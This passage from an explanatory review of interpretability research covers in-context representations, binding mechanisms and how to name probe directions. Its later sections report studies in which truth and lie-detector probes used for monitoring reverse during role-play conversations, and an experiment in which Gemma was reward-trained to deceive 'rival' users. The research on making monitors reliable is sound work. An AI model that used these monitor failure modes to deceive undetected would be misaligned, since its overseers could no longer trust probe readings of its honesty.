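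The researchers averaged the model's activations for each word over the most recent 50 tokens. They plotted the averages using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. As the sequence got longer, the words' positions in a late layer increasingly resembled the grid. In a similar experiment with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, consistent with their similar meanings, but almost opposite each other in layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

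To measure this, Park and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all pairs of neighbouring words i and j

Here h is a word's average activation. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. For three words in a row with activations 0, 1 and 2, it is 1 + 1 = 2. If the middle word's activation were 3 instead, it would be 9 + 1 = 10. Energy is also low if all the words have the same activation, so the researchers repeated the analysis with standardised activations and found a similar but noisier pattern. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise steeply. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to make predictions.

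A prompt doesn't always replace the old meanings of the words in it. Llama normally represents the days of the week as points around a circle. When Park and colleagues used a prompt that placed the days on a new ring in shuffled order, the original circle remained in the two directions with the most variation, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still predicted the next day according to the new ring. Someone who plotted only the first two directions would have concluded that the prompt had changed nothing.

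A label like "fruit" can therefore correctly describe what an early layer represents for "apple" but leave out most of what a late layer represents in the same prompt.

### Does the model use the new structure?

The grid could be a side effect of a much simpler process. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, ICLR Blogposts, 2026) attributes the result to two kinds of attention head, units in an attention layer that each move information between tokens in their own way. Previous-token heads copy information from each token to the next. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and retrieve the word that followed it. Together, they predict "bird" after "apple" if "bird" followed "apple" earlier. This rule always gives a valid next word in a walk on a grid.

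Arditi tested this by ablating heads in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 of them:

| Heads ablated | Accuracy | Grid pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 0.40 | Still visible |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Disrupted |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | Not reported |

The grid pattern can therefore persist even when the model's predictions fail. Arditi also showed how the pattern could arise by accident. Previous-token heads mix some of each word's representation into the next, and in a walk the previous word is always a neighbour on the grid. Arditi took 16 random vectors and added to each one the average of its neighbours' vectors. After this single step, a plot of the vectors showed a clear grid.

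Arditi acknowledges that this account doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many tokens, even though previous-token heads work from the start of the sequence. Real heads also transform what they copy, whereas the simulation only added the vectors.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying is only part of the explanation. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring that used the same 16 words. When each supplied half the sequence, they could recover both shapes from Llama's activations, in perpendicular directions. They would have expected copying to produce a single blend. They also added the average difference between activations in grid texts and ring texts to the activations at the last token of a ring text. This moved the model's preference 45% of the way from ring neighbours to grid neighbours, while random vectors of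 the same size had almost no effect.

In another experiment, they took the last token's activation from a grid text and inserted it into a ring text. In late layers, this made the model favour grid neighbours even when the ring text had never shown the two words together. They treat this as evidence against simple copying. However, the activation came from a run in which the model had read a long walk on the grid, so it could already have contained a prediction made by induction heads. The steering result is better evidence, although the effect was much weaker for the individual links that the ring text had never shown. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the overall structure operate together.

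Even if the structure influences the next word, the model may be unable to use it for anything else. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation inert in a given context if it is present in the activations but has no causal effect on the response. They tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B, and all four formed representations of the grid.

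In the first test, the walk appeared either in the model's unfinished reply, which the model only had to continue, or in the user's message, so that a few formatting tokens came between the walk and the answer. The models reliably chose a valid neighbour when continuing the reply but struggled when the walk was in the user's message, although their activations represented the grid about equally well in both cases.

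In the second test, the models were given a walk and then about ten examples of a rule, such as moving from each word to the one two steps below it, and had to apply the rule to a new word. Accuracy was about 40% on the four-by-four grid and usually lower on other layouts. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The words' activations also reflected the grid less accurately in the examples than in the walk, which suggests that the structure was partly lost by the time the models had to apply the rule.

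Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which write out their reasoning before answering. The models had some success when the words lay along a line but failed on grids, although Gemini applied the rule perfectly when it had the coordinates. Both date from 2025, and current models may do better.

These findings are compatible. The steering result comes from a model in the middle of a walk, where the structure and the copied word pairs favour the same kind of answer, whereas Lepori and colleagues tested whether the model could use the structure later or for another purpose. The name "map of the grid" suggests that the model can use the representation whenever it is relevant, and the evidence for that is poor. "Similarity between words that are neighbours in this prompt" describes the measurements without implying this.

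### The effect depends on how the context is structured

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* that results from walks on a grid, an unusual kind of text, may not carry over to other prompts. They treated the activations at successive tokens as points on a path and measured how sharply the path turned at each token. A straighter path should make the next token easier to predict by extending the line.

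In Gemma 2 27B, paths through the middle layers were straighter for natural text than for shuffled text. In walks on a six-by-six grid, the paths became straighter as the context grew, and the model's scores for valid neighbours rose almost in step. In another grid, each of 16 hidden positions produced one of four related words, and the researchers kept certain pairs of words from ever appearing next to each other. The model still favoured those pairs when their positions were neighbours. Copying exact word pairs can't explain this, but copying from similar words might, because the four words at each position had similar meanings.

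Prompts made of separate questions and answers gave a different pattern. In a list of countries and their capitals, the path through the fixed formatting before each answer became straighter with every example. The straightness of the path through the answers didn't change, even though Hosseini and colleagues included only cases that the model answered correctly. With riddles, the path through the answers became less straight. The model adapted to the prompt in all these tasks, but straightening accompanied its success only when the text was one continuous sequence.

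Hosseini and colleagues did not intervene on the paths, so straightening may result from good prediction rather than cause it. Anyone naming a representation needs to test a structure found in one format again in another, because a grid that appears during a walk may not form when the same words appear in a list of questions.

### How a model tracks which item goes with which

Models use some information that exists only in the prompt. If a prompt states that Ann loves ale and Joe loves jam, a model can output what Joe loves, although nothing in its training links Joe to jam. Researchers call this binding. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) outlines how explanations of it developed. Feng and Steinhardt proposed in 2023 that models represent items that belong together with a shared tag. Later work identified the tag with the group's position in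 the list, so that Joe and jam would both be tagged with something like "second".

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that place in the list is only one of three signals:

- The positional mechanism looks for the item at a particular place, such as the second pair.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the item that goes with a particular word, such as whatever goes with "Ann".
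- The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to the answer itself, such as "pie".

A model needs something like the reflexive mechanism because tokens can't attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the model processes "Tim" before it reaches "tea", so the activation for "Tim" can't include the fact that he loves tea. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model can find "tea", retrieve a pointer to "Tim" stored there, and use it to locate "Tim".

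All three mechanisms normally lead to the same answer, so watching a model answer correctly can't separate them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them with activation patching, which means replacing an activation from one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another. They used pairs of prompts like these:

| Place | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
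| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They ran the model on the second prompt and copied the last token's activation into a run on the first prompt, at a layer just before the model retrieves its answer. If the activation carries "second place", the model will answer "jam". If it carries "Ann", the answer will be "ale", which is what Ann loves in the first prompt. If it carries a pointer to "pie", the answer will be "pie". If the patch has no effect, the model will still answer "tea".

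The patch might also have produced "pie" by copying the finished answer instead of a pointer. To check, the researchers changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word absent from the first prompt. After the patch, the model did not answer "cod", which one would expect if the patch carried a pointer with nothing to point to. When they patched one layer later, after retrieval, the model did answer "cod". The activation therefore held a pointer before retrieval and the word itself afterward.

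With 20 groups in the list, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end. In the middle, where the position signal was blurred, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers were items near the right place. The other two mechanisms compensated. The reflexive mechanism mattered most when the answer was the first item in its group, and the lexical mechanism mattered most when the answer was the last. This pattern appeared in nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

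Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a formula that predicts the score of each item i in the list:

score(i) = w₁ · N(i; P, σ) + w₂ · [i = L] + w₃ · [i = R]

P, L and R are the places that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate. N is a bell curve centred on P, and its width σ is greatest when P is near the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w₂ and w₃ also vary with the place in the list. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula's predictions for Gemma 2 2B scored 0.95. A rule that always chose the item at place P scored 0.44, which was worse than giving every item the same probability (0.50). Replacing the bell curve with a single exact place lowered the full formula's score to 0.85, so the spread around P is an important part of the description.

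The balance also shifts as the prompt gets longer. Adding filler sentences between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism and made the positional one blurrier. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal almost disappeared for most of the first half of the list, except for the first group.

### Why the mix differs between models

The models in that study all used RoPE, a common way of giving attention information about token order, in every layer. Many newer models vary RoPE between layers or leave it out of some. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran the same kind of patching test on 22 models. The positional mechanism explained the largest share of answers in all 13 models that apply RoPE uniformly, and the lexical or reflexive mechanism did in the other nine. Among answers that one of the three mechanisms explained, the positional one accounted for 65% in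 Qwen 2.5 72B and 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model.

These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models that other researchers had trained identically except for how attention works. They divided the number of positional answers by the number of lexical and reflexive ones. The ratio was 0.30 in the first model, which used RoPE in every layer, and 0.40 in the second, where half the layers could attend to only the previous 128 tokens. It was 0.14 in the third, which had the same limit and no RoPE in the other half. A linear probe identified an item's place in a list of 20 with 95% accuracy in the first model and 83% in the third, while its accuracy on the item's partner stayed at about 99%. The third model apparently relied less on position because it represented position less accurately.

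The difference affected behaviour. In one test, the models had to find the value stored under one of four similar keys, each made of four words. When the keys shared two words, the model with RoPE everywhere was right 85% of the time and the model with the least RoPE was right 57% of the time. When the task was to return every value stored under one key, the model with the least RoPE scored 81% and the other scored 35%. A description such as "finds the answer by its place in the list" can therefore be largely right for one model and mostly wrong for another that gives the same answers on easy prompts.

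### Naming a signal by its role

In the patching experiment, the position signal from a prompt where Ann loved pie made the model answer "jam" in another prompt. Someone who had studied only the first prompt might have called the signal "pie" or "Ann". The name "second item in the list" predicts the result in both prompts. When the prompt determines what a signal stands for, the signal's role usually stays the same across prompts, so the role makes a better name.

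If "jam" is always second in the examples, both names fit, just as "doctor" and "male" did for the translation neuron. Researchers have to vary the word and its place separately:

| Test prompt | Prediction if the signal means "jam" | Prediction if it means "second item" |
|---|---|---|
| "Jam" is second | Active | Active |
| "Jam" is third | Active | Inactive |
| "Pie" is second | Inactive | Active |

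A signal that follows neither pattern may combine role and content. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found such combinations in Qwen3-32B. They gave the model descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits, such as "patient" or "brave". They then trained a probe with four alternative sets of weights, which they call slots, and let training determine which set to use for each character at each point in the text. One set learned to decode the trait of the character described in the current sentence, and another the trait of the previous character. The two sets were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. The model therefore represents "the current character is brave" and "the previous character was brave" along different directions, and the label "brave" would be incomplete for either.

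The two slots also have different uses. Bogdan and Lindsey took texts such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool" and patched the activations on Bob's sentence, which also carry information about Alice. The patch changed the model's answer about who came after Alice. It had virtually no effect on whether the model said that anyone was tall, or on whom it named as tall, although a probe could read Alice's trait from those activations. The model relied on Alice's own sentence for those questions. A fuller name for the second slot would be "trait of the previous character, used to relate neighbours", though that name might not fit other models. Most of the models they tested often misread sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", which put two bindings on one word, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually got them right.

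A role can have more than one part. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a table-like arrangement in which one number identifies the entity and another identifies the relation. For example, to find where a brush was designed, the model looks up the second entity and the second relation and retrieves "France". Linear methods can decode both numbers from the activations. The arrangement differs between texts by a shift in activation space, so a probe that correctly identifies "second entity" in one text may need adjusting to work in another.

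A role name should also include the span of text over which it applies. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports an experiment with two objects, each with one colour in reality and another in a painting. At the tokens for one object, a probe could read that object's colours only slightly better than the other object's, and the difference disappeared within about 16 filler sentences. The model apparently retrieves the colour from the original sentence when a question requires it, instead of keeping it in a lasting slot. Naming a feature "colour of the object" would wrongly suggest that the information is available throughout the text.

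The role itself can be easy to misidentify. Bogdan and Lindsey also studied conversations in which the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. During the assistant's turns, one slot held characters that the assistant had described earlier, and during the user's turns it held characters that the user had described earlier. Someone who looked only at the assistant's turns would have named the slot "what the assistant described", but "what the current speaker described earlier" fits both kinds of turn.

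Nobody has yet identified the role of context-binding latents. A provisional name such as "one of two contrasting ideas in the current text" is less informative than "casino facts", but it doesn't lead a reader to expect casinos in the next document. A tool could show this name with the passages in the current text where the latent has been active, so that the user can see what it currently stands for.

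## Checking whether a direction keeps its meaning through a conversation

Researchers usually name a probe's direction after the labels they used to fit it, such as "factual" or "deceptive". They fit most probes on short, separate prompts, but people who monitor models want to use them in long conversations. The scores can reverse in those conversations, so that false answers get the scores that true ones used to get. The reason for the reversal determines whether the direction needs a new name or whether the old name only needs to be limited to a narrower range of contexts.

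### How a "factuality" direction gets its name

Lampinen and colleagues fitted a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B using yes/no questions about basic science, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and about what kind of system the model is. "Yes" was the right answer to half of them, so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting the word "Yes". They ran the model on each question twice, followed once by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the residual stream at the answer. This let them see how the model represents both answers, including the one it wouldn't give.

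They then used logistic regression to find weights w and an offset b such that the score

φ = w·x + b

is positive for factual answers and negative for the others. The direction w gets the name "factuality" because the labels recorded which answers were factual. A tenth of the questions stayed out of the fitting, to check the probe and help choose the layer.

To follow the direction through a conversation, they calculated a margin:

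margin = sum over questions of (φ of the factual answer − φ of the other answer)

Suppose "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 on the question about sound, so the margin is 5. If "No" later falls to −1 and "Yes" rises to 2, the margin becomes −3 and the false answer scores higher. An equal shift in both scores leaves the margin unchanged.

### A direction that followed the expected answer

In a preliminary test, Lampinen and colleagues used a short script in which a user announces that it is opposite day, asks for the opposite of every real answer, and gets two wrong answers. On general questions afterward, Gemma's accuracy fell from 99% to 12%, and the margin turned negative. An "ethics" direction, fitted in the same way to questions about right and wrong, also reversed.

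The researchers had fitted the direction to questions with no earlier text, so the factual answer was always the answer the model was expected to give. Both "factual" and "expected" were equally good names for the direction on those questions, but the opposite-day results fit "expected" better. The researchers therefore fitted a new direction to questions with and without the opposite-day script, labelling the answers by fact in both cases. They used this more robust direction in the rest of their experiments.

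### Conversations that reverse one topic

The new direction still reversed in two longer conversations. One was the machine consciousness conversation described earlier. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Lampinen and colleagues chose this dramatic case because the right answers are less open to dispute. Gemma wrote neither conversation, but the researchers replayed both as though it had taken part.

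By the end, the margin was negative for questions about the topic of each conversation and roughly unchanged for general facts. Gemma's own accuracy changed in a similar way:

| Questions | No earlier text | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 78% | Not reported | 0% |

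When the model was giving only wrong answers about chakras, a monitor based on this direction would therefore have tended to rate them as factual.

Several comparisons suggest that the reversal depends on the role the model is playing. The result was similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, so replaying someone else's words did not cause the reversal. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Stories changed the readings far less than the conversations did. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect, and one about a conscious language model with the tested model's name had somewhat more.

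A further exchange could also partly undo the reversal. The researchers added one to the chakras conversation, in which the user said the model was under evaluation and the model criticised its earlier replies. The readings on chakras moved substantially back towards the facts, but the margin did not become reliably positive.

Steering gave less uniform results. Lampinen and colleagues steered with a different direction, fitted at the token just before the answer to predict whether the model would answer "Yes". Steering along it made "Yes" more likely when there was no earlier text, but made "No" more likely after the chakras conversation. On the consciousness questions, steering had similar effects before and after the conversation. This shows that a steering direction can reverse its effect. It doesn't show that the factuality direction influences answers, because the researchers read that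 direction only after the answer had appeared.

The evidence comes from only a few conversations and mostly from one model. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed hardly any. The researchers repeated only the opposite-day test on Qwen3 14B, because that model answered the consciousness questions at about chance level even without a conversation.

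Earlier work found smaller effects of context. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reported that even text irrelevant to a sentence's truth noticeably shifts the sentence along such directions.

### When two names fit the same examples

Opposite day revealed an ambiguity that Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied in a much simpler setting. A system prompt states a secret value, either 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it, and the model's task is to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The model answers with a letter, and the code changes on every trial, so that a probe can't succeed by learning which letter comes next. In this example, K means 1 and L means 0:

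| | An ally asks | A rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| Secret value | 1 | 1 |
| Answer the task prescribes | 1 | 0 |
| Letter for that answer | K | L |

On ally trials, the prescribed answer is always the secret value, so a "truth" probe and a "prescribed answer" probe are fitted to the same labels and come out identical. More data of the same kind can't show which name is right, as with "doctor" and "male" for the translation neuron. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

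The two names make opposite predictions on rival trials. To score them, Jayabahu used AUC (also written AUROC), which is the probability that a random example with the label 1 scores higher than a random example with the label 0. A score of 0 therefore means a perfectly reversed ranking. Here are four invented rival trials:

| Secret value | Prescribed answer | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
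| 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

There are four ways to pair a trial whose secret value is 1 with one whose secret value is 0. The trial with the value 1 scores higher in only one of them (0.6 against 0.4), so the AUC for truth is 0.25. For the prescribed answer the labels are swapped, so the AUC is 0.75, and the two figures always add up to 1. A truth probe that scores far below chance is therefore a good detector of the prescribed answer, unchanged.

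Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it deceived rivals on every test trial. At the last layer, probes fitted on ally trials scored an average of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, over three training runs. Probes fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations. A linear probe could therefore still find the secret value, and the 0.006 alone does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

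The better probe also had about twice as many examples, including labelled rival trials, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the two labels. A probe trained on examples where the two labels are identical also doesn't always follow the prescribed answer. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret value was. Probes fitted on ally trials in those models scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rival trials, so "truth" was the better name there.

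The game is very different from an ordinary conversation. The prompt states the secret value, so the probe may be detecting a copy of the prompt rather than something the model worked out. In another version, the model had to infer the value by comparing two numbers. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which makes simple copying unlikely in that version. But no model Jayabahu tested deceived rivals reliably in it.

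### Frozen and refitted probes

A probe's readings can also change because someone has refitted it. A frozen probe keeps the weights it learned in one context, while a refitted probe learns new weights in each context. A chart may give both the same name even though they use different directions.

Jayabahu compared frozen and refitted truth probes in Llama 3.1 8B, using 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and leaving the model's weights unchanged. A single probe, fitted with one wording and then frozen, scored at least 0.875 on rival trials with each of the other 14. Probes refitted on the ally trials for each wording scored anywhere from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. Taken alone, the low scores would suggest that some wordings reverse the model's representation of truth. But for the wording where the refitted probe scored 0.080, the frozen one scored 0.986 on the same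 trials, although both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly.

A refitted probe sometimes works better than a frozen one. Jayabahu also fitted probes on both kinds of trial where the prompt stated the value, then applied them unchanged to trials where the model had to infer it. In one reward-trained Gemma model, the frozen probe's score fell to 0.282, while probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000 by layer 24. Freezing a probe tests whether a named direction still works in a new context, while refitting tests whether any direction there separates the labels.

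A refitted probe may succeed for reasons unrelated to the original name. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, fitted probes to detect single questions that lack the information needed to answer them. They then applied the probes to 423 conversations in which a user reveals the conditions of a task one message at a time. In three of four models, the original probes, left unchanged, scored 0.20–0.55 in the middle and late layers. Probes refitted on the conversations reached about 0.93, but a classifier that saw only the words in the user's messages did about as well. The refitted direction may therefore track which words have appeared so far, and calling it "information is missing" would need further evidence.

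Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a frozen probe may fail simply because the direction has rotated. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) therefore refitted their truth probes for each fine-tuned model, but kept the original probe when they changed only the prompt. Fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples that make a model broadly harmful rotated the direction to a cosine of about 0.58 with the original. On the refitted probe, false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities moved towards the "true" side. The original probe showed an equal or larger shift, so refitting did not cause the result.

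### Three explanations of a reversal

A reversal can therefore come about in three ways:

| Explanation | What happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The probe was refitted | The two readings come from different directions | Apply one frozen probe in both contexts |
| The name was wrong from the start | The direction always tracked something else, which used to coincide with the concept | Test it where the concept and its rivals disagree |
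| The representation changed | The name was right, but the model now represents the same statements differently | Rule out the other two, then look for a direction that works in both contexts |

With a frozen probe, a reversal means that the activations moved relative to the direction. The direction's meaning may have changed, or the direction may still have been tracking the same thing as before.

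Lampinen and colleagues kept their probe frozen during each conversation, so refitting can't explain the reversals they found. In the warm-up, the direction was clearly misnamed, because it followed the expected answer. Fitting across opposite day ruled out that explanation, but the direction could still have tracked what the current character believes. A person who plays opposite day still knows the real answers, so the character's beliefs matched the facts in every example used for fitting. They stop matching once the character claims to be a god. A direction that tracked the character's beliefs would reverse on chakras, stay the same on general science and reverse repeatedly in the argument between two copies, as this one did.

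Jayabahu's experiments show that such ambiguities occur and can produce extreme scores, but they can't settle whether this account is right because they include none of the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues used. Moreover, fitting across opposite day was meant to remove the simplest ambiguity in the game, which is between the truth and the prescribed answer.

Political role-play produces a similar pattern. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) fitted truth and morality probes on uncontroversial statements, then told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. The frozen probes remained accurate on ordinary statements, with one partial exception, but their outputs on controversial statements differed between the two personas. For actions that conservatives typically endorse, the probes' median probability of "acceptable" was 3–21%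 under the liberal persona and 67–97% under the conservative one, depending on the type of probe.

They also built directions for opposites such as good–bad and liberal–conservative separately under each persona. Words on the liberal side tended to be on the good side under the liberal persona, and this relation reversed under the conservative one. Because the directions were refitted for each persona, we can't tell from this result alone whether the activations changed or the directions did. The frozen probes are better evidence that the activations changed.

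Sturgeon and colleagues found that truth readings moved much less. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin and measured how it represented claims the figure would have believed but that are now known to be false. The prompts changed what the model said far more than they changed the truth readings. The choice of claims may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results, since a model has a firmer basis for rejecting the luminiferous aether than for taking a side on gun ownership. It may also matter that Sturgeon and colleagues read the activation at the end of the statement, while Kozlowski and colleagues read it at the last token before the reply, where the model may already be preparing its answer.

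Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence that many truth probes were misnamed, in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They collected true answers that models gave as ordinary assistants and false ones that the same models gave as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then placed both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, so that a probe couldn't tell them apart by recognising the prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, the score of one earlier probe, which relies on asking the model whether it has just lied, fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

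To find out what the probes were tracking, they built tests in which the true answer was the less likely one, contradicted a character's private belief, or broke an instruction. A prompt in the instruction test might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets and offer "(13)" and "[11]". Every earlier probe but one scored below 0.4 on this test, so most of them ranked the wrong answer in the requested format above the correct answer in the wrong format. "Follows instructions" would have been a better name for those probes than "true".

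Von Klinski and colleagues then fitted a new probe on simple facts plus questions where the prompt required the wrong answer. It scored 1.000 on all three tests and 0.976 when both answers appeared under the same character prompt. There is therefore a direction that still separates true from false answers during role-play, at least in single-turn conversations.

This is hard to reconcile with the reversals in long conversations. Both teams fitted their probes on examples where the model should give wrong answers, and both studied Gemma 3 27B, where the new probe also stayed above 0.90. But the newer study used brief character prompts and read the token that ends the reply, while the older one used long conversations and read the word "Yes" or "No". The two studies also used different questions. Applying the newer probe to the chakras conversation would help show which difference matters.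 If it stayed correct, the older direction's name was incomplete. If it also reversed, the case for a change in representation would be stronger.

This kind of change doesn't necessarily destroy information. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) measured, in four models, how the separation between true and false statements changes in direction and size when context is added. Jayabahu summarises the result as rotation and scaling, which would explain why an old probe can fail while a new one succeeds.

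### Another rival name: the likely answer

In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that directions named "correct", "safe" or "unbiased" actually track the probability the model assigns to each answer, summed over every wording of that answer. Models usually assign higher probability to correct answers, so correctness and probability coincide in most datasets.

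Researchers separated the effects of correctness and probability by choosing which answer pairs to train the probe on. When the correct answer was the more probable one in each training pair, the probe picked correct answers on new questions better than a simple ranking by average log-probability did. When the wrong answer was more probable, the probe did worse than that ranking, even though the labels still marked the correct answers. Some probes were trained only on pairs of wrong answers, with the more probable one labeled positive, and they still tended to pick correct answers on new questions.

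This is strong evidence about probes fitted in the usual way, but it doesn't cover every truth direction. Von Klinski and colleagues designed a probe that ranked true answers first even when the context made them less likely. Fitting across opposite day should also rule out "likely answer" as the meaning of the direction in Gemma, because Gemma gave wrong answers to most questions on opposite day.

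A direction's meaning can also depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Probes from between layers 4 and 10 labelled nearly all similar statements correctly, but nearly all negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", incorrectly. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers. Directions for the truth of arithmetic became readable at much later layers than those for simple facts, and telling the model to judge correctness also changed the directions. "Truth in Llama 3.1 8B" is therefore too broad a name for a direction from one layer and one type of prompt.

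### The best direction for reading a concept may not be the best for changing it

A probe's direction can reveal a concept without controlling it, so reusing that direction for steering, as people often do, can fail. For example, suppose activations have two coordinates, and true statements differ from false ones by (2, 1) on average. Within each group, the first coordinate has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25. The second coordinate separates the groups more reliably, even though their averages differ more on the first. Dividing each difference by the variance gives the best direction for telling the groups apart, which is (0.5, 4), or (1, 8) after rescaling.

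The average activations for true and false statements are 2.2 standard deviations apart along (1, 8), compared with 1.2 along (2, 1). But pushing an activation along (1, 8) moves it mainly in the second coordinate, while true and false statements typically differ mainly in the first. The push may therefore move the activation outside the range normal for either kind of statement.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

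w ∝ (Σ + rI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the two averages, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small r gives a direction like (1, 8), and a very large r gives the plain difference, (2, 1). To compare steering fairly, they set the strength of each direction so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, then measured each direction's effect.

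In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, the best probe was never the best direction for steering. The best probes had an AUC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the plain difference, but the directions that steered best were closer to the plain difference. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe changed the model's preference for true answers 21–64% as much as steering with the plain difference did. The order was the same in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

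Sentiment was partly an exception, because the best probe steered about as well as the plain difference, and a direction between them steered 27–56% better. That gain shrank or vanished when the researchers used the same kind of text for probing and steering, so it is probably weak evidence about sentiment itself.

Jayabahu found a similar split in a model instructed to deceive rivals. When the secret value was 1, steering along a direction fitted only on ally trials moved the share of truthful answers to rivals between 16% and 93%. A direction fitted on both ally and rival trials read the truth more accurately, but steering along it moved that share only between 37% and 52%.

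Even a good steering direction may favour different answers in different contexts. Yu and colleagues steered a small Gemma 3 model along a fixed vector meant to favour correct answers. The vector favoured the correct answer when the model already gave it a higher probability than the wrong one, and favoured the wrong answer otherwise. Something similar might explain why steering reversed after the chakras conversation, although Lampinen and colleagues didn't test this.

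### A procedure for naming a probe direction

1. **List the rival names before fitting.** For a truth probe, these include the expected answer, the likely answer, obedience to an instruction, the current character's belief and the presence of "not". For each pair of names, count the fitting examples on which they disagree. If there are none, the data can't separate them.

2. **Add examples on which they disagree.** Questions that call for a wrong answer separate truth from obedience, and negated statements separate it from wording. For deception, this requires labelled examples of the model deceiving, which someone monitoring a new model may not have.

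3. **Test each rival separately.** Reverse the usual relation between the concept and one rival, and check whether the AUC stays well above 0.5. A score near 0 suggests that the rival is the better name. Good scores don't rule out rivals that nobody has listed. On Gemma 4 31B, one probe passed all three tests by von Klinski and colleagues almost perfectly, yet scored 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

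4. **Freeze the probe and follow it through whole conversations.** At several turns, ask general questions and questions about the current topic, and report them separately. An average over both could hide a complete reversal on the topic. Include conversations in which the model takes on a role, and stories on the same subject for comparison.

5. **Refit the probe in the new context and report both scores.** If only the refitted probe works, the information is still available but the old name belongs to a direction that no longer finds it. Compare the refitted probe with a classifier that sees only the text, in case the words alone explain its success.

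6. **Test steering separately.** Measure the effect at several turns and compare the probe's direction with the plain difference between the averages. If the direction reads a concept well but barely changes the output, call it a detector of that concept.

7. **Put the tested conditions in the name.** Record the model, layer, token and prompt format, along with any topic on which the readings reversed.

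The label "factuality" for the direction in Gemma 3 27B would become something like "factual answers to general yes/no questions, read at the answer token; can reverse on topics where the model has taken on a role". If later tests show that the direction follows the beliefs of the character the model is playing, a shorter label, "what the current character accepts as true", would also predict the reversals.

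## Checking that the feature recurs across training runs and checkpoints

A label belongs to one latent in one dictionary. If someone retrains the SAE, its latents come out in a different order, and latent 4,071, once labeled "French text", may now respond to semicolons. If the new dictionary has a matching latent, researchers can find it and reuse the label. If there is no match, any monitor or steering method that relied on the label stops working. Researchers also have reason to doubt that the label ever described the model rather than just that dictionary.

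### Finding the same latent in another run

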